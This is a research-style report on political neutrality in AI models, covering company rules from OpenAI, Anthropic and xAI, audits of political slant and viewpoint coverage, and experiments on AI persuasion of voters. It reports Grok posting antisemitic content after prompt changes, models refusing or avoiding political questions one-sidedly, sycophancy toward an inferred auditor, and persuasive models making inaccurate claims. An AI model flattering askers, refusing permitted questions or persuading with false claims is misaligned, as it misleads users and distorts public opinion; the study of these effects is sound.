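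| Sides weighted by evidence | Of a panel of economists, 93% thought it cheaper than fuel-economy rules and 2% did not. Whether it is fair is a separate question. | Dissent on the cost exists but is rare. | Tested: people do respond to such figures, though paired comments weaken the impression of consensus. |
| Omission of a position | A comparison of the tax with fuel-economy rules that leaves out the option of doing neither. | Doing neither is not a serious option. | Only plausible. Simonovits's results do suggest that the remaining options would look less centrist. |
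| Refusal | The assistant declines to discuss political questions. | The subject is improper or dangerous. | Only plausible. |

The flat assertion also shows how an answer can make an opinion seem to have more expert support than it does. The economists agreed only that a carbon tax was cheaper than certain alternatives, but a reader could easily think they also agreed that a government should impose one.

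The participants in these experiments read articles, tables and survey questions, and users may read an assistant's answers differently. If an assistant lists pros and cons for every question, even whether to buy a dog from a breeder, its users may learn that the format doesn't indicate how experts are divided. Koehler's results give some reason to doubt this, because the comments affected his participants even though they knew he had deliberately chosen one from each side.

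Omission is probably the hardest form for a user to correct, because someone who has never heard of a position can't notice that it is missing. A refusal is easy to recognise, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can still be biased if an assistant refuses requests from only one political side. The paper also describes avoidance, in which the assistant gives related information without answering. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, for example, the assistant might reply that the current share is 30%. The user may take this fact as an endorsement of the status quo.

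### The companies' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains some of the most detailed public rules for sorting questions by how a model should answer them. Under the October 2025 version, a model asked a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, because OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights.

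For questions with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when half the public holds a belief that almost no researcher shares, and the rule doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* criticised the company's 2024 draft for both-sidesism and for giving popular opinion too much influence over what deserves attention.

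OpenAI's own examples don't always apply the weighting. When a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the approved answer has one paragraph on the benefits and one on the drawbacks, with no indication of how many economists or voters take either side. That may be the right way to answer a question about values, but it is closer to presenting two equal sides than to weighting them.

OpenAI's rules list "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusal to engage with controversial topics among the ways a model could steer its user. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented this approach as a commitment to intellectual freedom. A user can also ask for a one-sided case. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model agrees to argue that Stalin was a good leader, while noting that his regime caused millions of deaths. The model is therefore meant to express a much wider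 range of opinions on request than it does by default. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* was sceptical that a model could add "important context" to a sensitive subject without entering the controversy.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only explicit instructions can override the default of objectivity. The company promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise does not cover slant that enters by accident during training, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

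Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts more weight on disagreement among informed people. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to be reticent about its own opinions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should state the conclusion plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some users won't like it. In its guidance on political even-handedness, Anthropic also asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to partisan ones and to be able to make the best case for most viewpoints. Under this approach, a belief doesn't become an open question merely because it is popular, but someone still has to decide who counts as reasonable and informed.

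xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published instructions that its software gives to its assistant, Grok. In July 2025 these told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI thus gave less weight than OpenAI to the consensus of established sources. It also made explicit that social disapproval was no reason to leave a claim out.

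Changes to Grok's instructions altered its political answers several times that year. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI attributed the remarks to an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions. In July, shortly after the company added the line about politically incorrect claims, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI deleted the line and later apologised. It blamed an update that had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, including one not to worry about offending politically correct people.

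A few sentences were apparently enough to move a subject across Hallin's boundaries for many users at once. The answers were so strange that people noticed within days or hours. A subtler instruction, such as one that changed only the order of the arguments, might go unnoticed. Yet in Koehler's economics experiment, participants were more willing to base policy on the panel's opinion when the comment from the economist who agreed came first (3.25 versus 2.87 on a five-point scale).

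A company's rules are also an imperfect guide to what its assistant does. Fisher and colleagues put several kinds of question to four models that were current in early 2025 and classified the form of each answer. One set asked for opinions on rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the researchers thought these questions deserved direct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a direct answer 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of cases and avoided the question in another 17%, so it mostly treated these rights as disputed. On ordinary political questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. All four models are now old, but the results suggest that one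 assistant may treat a question as settled while another treats it as disputed.

### Experts, the public and the law

Any rule for sorting questions needs a standard for deciding when a dispute is over. Companies could follow expert agreement, public opinion or the law, but these often give different results.

Whether an assistant presents human-caused global warming as settled or disputed depends on whose opinion it follows. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024) puts agreement among climate scientists at 97%, so a rule that followed experts would have the assistant state human causation as fact. *Partisan Group Identity and Belief in Human-Caused Climate Change* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2016) describes an American public starkly divided by party over whether human behaviour is the dominant cause, so a rule that followed public opinion would have it present two sides. The law offers little guidance,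 because a parliament can't determine why the atmosphere warmed, even though it can set a target for emissions.

Experts have the best claim here because the question is empirical. Following the public would also risk reinforcing a mistake. According to the *Consensus Handbook*, people on average think about 67% of climate scientists agree, and only 13% of Americans know that the figure is above 90%. These numbers are several years old, but they illustrate how an assistant could confirm a misperception by presenting the public's division as a division among scientists. A correct answer still won't look neutral to everyone, because where the parties disagree about the science, stating it plainly means agreeing with one party more than the other.

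The carbon tax is harder to classify because it raises both an empirical question and a question of values. Economists can compare the costs of different policies, but they have no special authority on whether rural drivers should pay more for fuel so that later generations have a cooler climate. An assistant that follows expert agreement has to separate the two questions, even though the user asked them as one.

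Doctors know what euthanasia involves and philosophers know the arguments about it, but neither profession can settle whether it is right in the way climate scientists can settle whether the planet is warming. The law is definite but differs between countries. Dutch doctors may perform euthanasia under strict conditions, while Polish doctors may not. An assistant that followed local law would therefore present the same act as acceptable to Dutch users and unacceptable to Polish users. Public opinion also varies between countries and changes over the decades.

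OpenAI treats euthanasia as an open question and slavery as a closed one because slavery violates fundamental human rights. Few people would object to the result, but some opponents of euthanasia believe it violates the right to life, and some supporters believe a ban violates a person's right to decide about their own death. If either group is right, euthanasia belongs in the same category as slavery. By treating it as open, OpenAI implicitly accepts neither claim. The law and public opinion are hardly safer standards. In Georgia in 1850, the law and most white people supported slavery, so a rule that followed them would have treated abolition as the deviant view.

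### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues accept that no assistant can be completely neutral. They argue that the moderate position between left and right is itself political, that saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and that even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. Neutrality is also hard to test, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be certain of the intentions behind it. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to individual answers, where an assistant might refuse, present all reasonable views or label a biased answer as biased. Others apply to an assistant's behaviour as a whole, or to the range of assistants on the market.

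One might object that it makes no sense to approach a point that doesn't exist. However, people can recognise some kinds of unequal treatment without knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would be. For what they call uniform neutrality, Fisher and colleagues write

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*),

where *M* is the assistant's answer, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background information, such as the user's location. Someone in a conservative state who asks where to register to vote should get the same help as someone in a liberal state. They apply the same idea to topics, so that an assistant asked how it feels about Trump should express a similar sentiment when asked about Obama. Researchers can check this by comparing answers. Anthropic's own test of even-handedness does something similar with paired requests from opposite political sides. But an assistant could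 give everyone the same slanted answer and still satisfy the formula.

Presenting all reasonable views, which is close to what other researchers call Overton pluralism, would address that problem more directly. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the philosopher John Rawls, from whom Fisher and colleagues take the idea, deliberately left the term vague. Fisher and colleagues also warn that long lists of views can overwhelm readers and that equal treatment can make weak claims look credible, as Koehler's results would suggest.

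Approximation therefore seems more promising for handling questions that people already agree are controversial than for deciding which questions are controversial. A company can make its assistant treat supporters and opponents of a carbon tax more evenly and measure the improvement. But this won't settle whether the answer should include, as a third side, the view that the climate isn't warming.

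Fisher and colleagues suggest that competition could make any one company's decision matter less. If assistants had different political leanings and users knew what they were, people could compare them as they compare newspapers. In early 2025, they thought this was still far off, because most models leaned liberal and companies seldom disclosed political biases. Their formal condition is that the variance of the assistants' answers to a question exceeds some threshold *k*:

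Var({*M*ᵢ(*x*)}) > *k*.

This condition is weaker than the idea behind it, because variance measures how much the answers differ, not whether they cover both sides. If some assistants mildly supported a carbon tax and the rest strongly supported it, their answers could meet the condition even though none opposed the tax.

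## What range of political views AI models express, and how it is measured

Researchers separately measure the slant of a model's default answers (their consistent political lean), its expressible range (the views it can argue for when asked), and the share of reasonable positions that appear in a single answer. For example, an assistant that favours a carbon tax by default may still write a forceful speech against the tax if a user asks for one, and its default answer may or may not mention the rural drivers and free-market economists who object. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating language models, makes nearly the same distinctions.

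The second premise is that assistants rank opinions in similar ways for many users. Whether this is true depends mostly on the assistants' default answers and on what a single answer includes.

### Eight personas on a political map

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi measured the political positions that 27 models from eight providers express by default, and the range of positions they can express. They used the Political Compass, an online test of 62 propositions that places people on two axes, from economic left to right and from socially liberal to authoritarian. Models often refuse to say whether they agree with a political statement, so the researchers asked for a short essay on each proposition instead. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rated how far each essay agreed or disagreed with the proposition. The researchers checked these ratings by judging 248 essays themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched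 their judgment of whether an essay agreed or disagreed 90.3% of the time.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi determined each model's default position from essays it wrote without an assigned role. They then told the model to adopt eight extreme personas in turn, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian", and plotted the resulting essays on a map. They measured the model's range as the percentage of the map that these points enclosed. Each axis runs from −10 to 10, so a model whose points enclosed only the square from −5 to 5 on both axes would cover 100 of the map's 400 square units, or 25%.

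The table shows some of the results. Negative numbers are left-wing on the economic axis and liberal on the social one.

| Model | Default, economic | Default, social | Share of map covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | 2.4 | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
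| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −6.6 | −6.9 | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |

Coverage ran from 0.3% to 67.5%, and most models covered less than half the map. Few wrote strongly authoritarian essays or libertarian ones, which combine free markets with social liberty. Newer models tended to cover more of the map, while their default positions were further left and more liberal. This trend was clearest in Meta's Llama models, but some models didn't fit it. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, had the most liberal default of all, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 covered less than half as much of the map as an older Qwen model.

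One objection to using personas is that they may measure how well a model follows instructions rather than which views it will express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi reply that they wanted to find out where models would stop following the instruction. But a model can fail to express a persona's views either because its training discourages them or because it is bad at role-playing, as small, older models often are. Some of the increase in range from Llama 2 to Llama 4 may therefore come from better role-playing.

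The two Claude models had the same slightly authoritarian default position but very different ranges. That position is odd for models that other audits place on the left, and the scoring may simply give the same coordinates to any model that doesn't commit to a view. Newer models have replaced all 27, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the method shows why a model's default position is a poor guide to its range. A wide range also matters little to users who see only the default.

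### From questionnaires to ordinary requests

Many audits make a model choose between fixed answers. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, object that real conversations rarely take this form, and that models often express a different stance when they can write freely. They collected requests for writing help from real conversations with assistants and removed the subject of each, which left 3,916 templates with the users' misspellings intact. They then inserted 212 political issues into the templates. For the main tests, they ran 1,000 templates per issue on ten models and used another model to classify the stance of each response, from entirely in favour to entirely against.

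Even when the request took no side, each model gave the same kind of response in at least half its texts on at least 156 of the 212 issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of those it consistently took one side. It wrote against racism and domestic violence, as most people would want, and stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it wrote almost entirely in favour of gender-inclusive language, an issue that divides Americans.

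For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On eight issues they were more extreme than the voters of either party. Visitors to iSideWith choose to take part, so they may not represent voters in general.

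The same research gives a more realistic view of the range of opinions a model can express than the personas do. GPT-4o-mini consistently complied with requests for a text about something being good on 167 of the 212 issues, and with requests for a text about something being bad on 197. It often added unrequested opposing points. Across all ten models, the more one-sidedly a model wrote in favour of an issue by default, the less often it produced a wholly negative text on request. A model's range is therefore distinct from its default, but a strong default can narrow the range.

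Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, suspected that models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users, extends to the people who audit them. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three sets of political questions and changed only what the asker said about himself. On the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were by default closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of items. When the asker said "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", this share fell to 14–43%. A matching introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

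Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unexplained multiple-choice question as coming from a liberal academic. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. However, a model's account of itself may not describe how it produced an answer, as the researchers caution. The models' default answers also already leaned left, so they had more room to move right than left.

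The shift weakens the second premise for users whose politics an assistant can detect. Users rarely state their party when they ask about a policy such as rent control, but a long conversation or an assistant's saved notes may reveal it. Törnberg and Schimmel used fixed answer options, so Röttger's objection applies to their results too. However, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a related effect in free text, where models' answers covered fewer of the views held by a crowd of people once the user's belief was known.

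### Thirty words and an essay

The audits so far mostly tested models that companies have since replaced. In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test of newer models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

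The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, describes a replication that removed these instructions one after another. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's reported result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
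| Same, without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The replicator suspects that the word "essay" made the models more likely to argue for one side, although the measured effect was within the margin of error.

The last row depends on a debatable choice about which questions to include. The replicator kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would say no, so the question is a poor test of party bias, but it is a good test of which opinions a model treats as unacceptable. The filter removes many questions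 of this kind.

An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. In a stricter scoring of the answers behind the last row, AI judges found at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. The Post's figure greatly exaggerated how often ChatGPT leaves out the right, but the replication still found a leftward lean.

### Slant as readers see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant in AI models' answers by asking ordinary readers to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them. This produced 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

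Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. For example, one of Alibaba's models argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Participants saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They saw the second-most left-leaning slant in xAI's models, which the company promotes as unbiased. When the researchers told models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and were more willing to use them.

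Readers' perceptions matter here because people learn what is acceptable from an answer as they understand it. But those perceptions don't measure accuracy. Hall accepts that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted, and a neutral-sounding one may be wrong. The three researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they were assessing how users perceive models' default slant, not the companies' motives.

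Results for Google's models also depend heavily on the measure. Readers found them the most neutral, but Azzopardi and Moshfeghi placed Gemini 2.0 Flash's default position well to the left. A model may take left-wing positions when it has to write an essay for or against a proposition, but give a balanced answer to an open question.

### A moderate average can hide strong positions

A model that is conservative on guns and liberal on health care may look moderate overall. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this pattern in 31 models (*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, 2025). They told the models to pretend to be a member of Congress, a Supreme Court judge or a voter, and gave them bills, cases and survey questions that people had already decided or answered.

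How liberal the models seemed depended on the comparison. They fell in the middle of the main dimension that separates the parties in Congress. On a second dimension, usually interpreted as reflecting views on civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. In a comparison with 60,000 voters, most models resembled people who call themselves strong Democrats.

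The averages also hid large differences between topics. Mistral Nemo, from the French company Mistral, was strongly liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and the police. Other models had their most conservative positions on abortion, government spending or climate.

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured inconsistency by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1 and calculating the variance. This adds less than it seems to. When answers can take only these two values,

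variance = 1 − *m*²,

where *m* is the average answer. A model whose answers balance exactly has an average of zero and the highest possible variance, even if it only just preferred each answer it gave. A choice between "support" and "oppose" can't distinguish mild views from extreme ones. The comparison by topic is better evidence, because it sets a model's positions on guns or health care beside those of real partisans.

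The same researchers tested whether a model's positions affect its users. They recruited 1,500 people online and asked each four policy questions. For some questions, chosen at random, participants first spent at least three minutes with a chatbot whose underlying model had strong views on the topic. About two-thirds of their messages were requests for information. Those who had used the chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model favoured. Interest in politics, news consumption and familiarity with chatbots made no significant difference.

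Because the researchers chose models with extreme positions on each topic, their results don't estimate the effect of a typical conversation. But they do show that a model's average position across topics would be a poor guide to its influence. Someone who asks Mistral Nemo about policing gets its position on policing, which its liberal views on health care don't offset.

### How many positions fit in one answer

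In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed three ways a model could represent disagreement. It could present several reasonable answers at once (Overton pluralism), adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. They counted an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it, though not conclusively, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

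Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the first idea into a score. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable viewpoints on question *x*, then a model's coverage of the question is

coverage = (viewpoints in *W*(*x*) that the answer represents) / (all viewpoints in *W*(*x*)).

The model's score is its average coverage over all questions, so a perfect score is 1.

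The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, roughly representative of the population, and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own opinion, voted on other people's, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if people in that group rated the answer at least 4 on average.

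The question on gun control produced six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. An answer that represented only these two groups would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by their number of supporters, and would give the same answer about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores, and the other seven models received zero.

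Over all 60 questions, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. All eight answers to each question combined scored 0.69, meaning that nearly a third of the viewpoints appeared in none of them. In the weighted version, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than a hypothetical model that covered just the most common viewpoint on each question.

These scores probably understate the range of opinions the models express. An answer can mention an opinion accurately without making its supporters feel represented, which would explain how seven models could score zero on gun control. Some viewpoints also had very few supporters, because about 60 people answered each question and the algorithm allowed groups of one. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but those four accounted for 6.8% of participants,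 or about four people. It isn't clear that an answer should include every opinion held by one person in sixty.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used an AI judge to predict how people would rate newer models on the 15 most political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all the models tested. The researchers also compared their coverage scores with how slanted participants in Westwood and colleagues' study had found the models. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, but the correlation (−0.41) is weak evidence of a trade-off because the comparison included only seven models. Coverage and perceived slant are still distinct, since an answer can avoid offending either party by leaving out most of what people think. Meta reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3, yet Llama 4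 scored slightly lower on coverage.

Post-training can increase how much a single answer covers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of variety after post-training to longer answers, each of which combines information that a model without post-training would have spread over several answers. Answer length may also explain why the Post's 30-word limit had such a large effect, since a short answer has little room for a second opinion.

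Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained models directly for coverage. During training, a model received a reward for each answer, which was roughly

*R* = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + a small bonus for correct format.

Coverage was the share of a reference list of perspectives that the answer matched, and uniqueness was the share of its points that did not repeat one another. When training left out the uniqueness term, the model wrote longer and longer answers. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 on the researchers' own test, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, explicitly told to give several perspectives, scored 39.2. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan's benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 to 0.428.

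The small model scored only 0.337 on that benchmark before training, even with instructions, so low coverage results at least partly from how companies train their models. But a language model wrote most of the reference perspectives, and people only reviewed them. An opinion missing from that list could not earn any reward.

### Company tests and voting advice

In October 2025, OpenAI published its own test of political bias, which used about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically loaded, on 100 topics. A model graded the answers for faults such as personal political opinions and uneven coverage. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias. That estimate covers all responses, including recipes and code, so it is weak evidence of how often political answers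 are biased.

A test Anthropic published in November 2025 compared several companies' models on 1,350 pairs of requests. By its measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude was also the main grader, though Gemini scored higher. The test mostly measures whether a model helps both political sides equally well when asked, which is closer to measuring the range of views it can express than its default slant. A model could score well and still favour one side when nobody has specified a viewpoint.

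Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of invented voters and asked which party each voter should choose. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's radical-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. The chatbots recommended one of these two parties even to some voters whose views exactly matched those of a smaller party.

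The chatbots narrowed a large field of parties to its two best-known poles. A test for left-right slant could have missed this, because errors towards opposite ends partly cancel out. Danish researchers led by Stephanie Brandl tested several chatbots in February and March 2026 and also recommended against using them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

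### How similar the models are

Röttger and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each of 212 issues, they measured how much two models differed in the share of their texts that supported, opposed or were neutral on the issue, or refused to address it, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different). Every pair of models differed by less than 0.03 on average. Some of this agreement is expected, since any commercial model will write against domestic violence, but the models also agreed on most contested issues.

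The largest models from each developer differed most clearly on China. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen often wrote favourably about China's political system and neutrally about its internet restrictions, while the others were more critical. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, also found that Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

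Companies that set out to build less left-leaning assistants have had limited success. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok's developers trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their output. In a separate test of seven chatbots, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that only Grok had changed much in response to the new political climate in Washington.

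Aldahoul and colleagues found much more variety than Röttger and colleagues. Aldahoul's team included some very small models and asked for one-word answers, which can make a slight difference look like a disagreement. Röttger's method is closer to what people ask assistants to do, so its results deserve more weight. But Röttger's team classified only the stance of each text, and two essays in favour of a policy may give quite different reasons. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download.

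The leading assistants therefore tend to lean in a similar direction on most issues, at least for users who haven't revealed their politics. They differ more in how they present the other side. When asked the same short political questions in June 2026, Gemini usually gave both sides, while ChatGPT usually gave one. Two people who asked different assistants about a carbon tax might get a similar idea of which answer was better, but only one might learn that the other answer had respectable defenders.

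## What happens when an AI system is told to persuade

The leading assistants lean in similar directions on most issues, but this can affect public opinion only if their answers influence the people who read them. The easiest way to start testing this third premise is to study deliberate persuasion. Researchers instruct a model to win someone over to a position, let the two exchange messages, and measure how far the person's opinion moves. Companies don't normally give their assistants such instructions, so the results are a rough upper bound on how much one ordinary conversation could change a person's own attitude, but not on what years of daily use could do.

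### How researchers calculate the effect

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

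The persuasion effect is

effect = average agreement afterwards (treatment group) − average agreement afterwards (control group).

The control group had no persuasive conversation. Random assignment should give both groups similar opinions at the start, so the difference between them at the end measures the conversation's effect. Comparing each person's two ratings would be less reliable, because answers drift when people see the same question twice. The researchers use the first rating only to adjust for chance differences between the groups.

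Some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instead of talking to it. The message had an effect of 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further. The conversation was therefore 52% more persuasive, which sounds like a bigger difference than 3.6 points. For GPT-4o, the paper reports that conversation had a 41% advantage, but its figures work out to 48%.

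As with the Sky News interviews, an average effect in points doesn't measure how many people changed sides. The effect of talking to GPT-4o also faded, and 36% to 42% of it remained when the researchers contacted participants again a month later.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions, and checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made. The table shows how some of these changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

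| Change | Gain in persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points | Higher, among models with the same post-training |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points | Down about 13 points |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one that a second model predicted would persuade most (Llama models) | 2.3 points | Down 2 points |
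| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 points | Down from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is probably the most relevant to ordinary assistants. As far as the researchers could tell, the versions differed only in their post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness was twice the expected gain from a tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI's reasons for the changes are unknown, but an update meant to make an assistant more helpful could presumably also make it more persuasive.

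Giving the model information about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for holding an opinion, added only 0.4 points. This result is reassuring about secret manipulation, but less so about the public as a whole, because if much the same arguments work on most people, a shared slant can push many users the same way without tailoring.

Persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Many of the added claims were wrong, but their being false doesn't seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in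 those conversations were inaccurate.

More recent models can persuade people better than elite debaters can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. The AI kept most of its lead even after the debaters had trained against it. Its replies normally ran to almost 300 words and arrived immediately. The lead vanished when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did. Ordinary assistants also give long, immediate answers, so this advantage does not depend on an instruction to persuade.

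### Candidates, ballot measures and advertisements

People's views of famous politicians are harder to move. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris model.

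The effects were several times larger in Massachusetts, where Lin's team tested arguments about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The team also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) writes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that opposition voters across Lin's and Hackenburg's experiments in many cases moved by 10 points or more.

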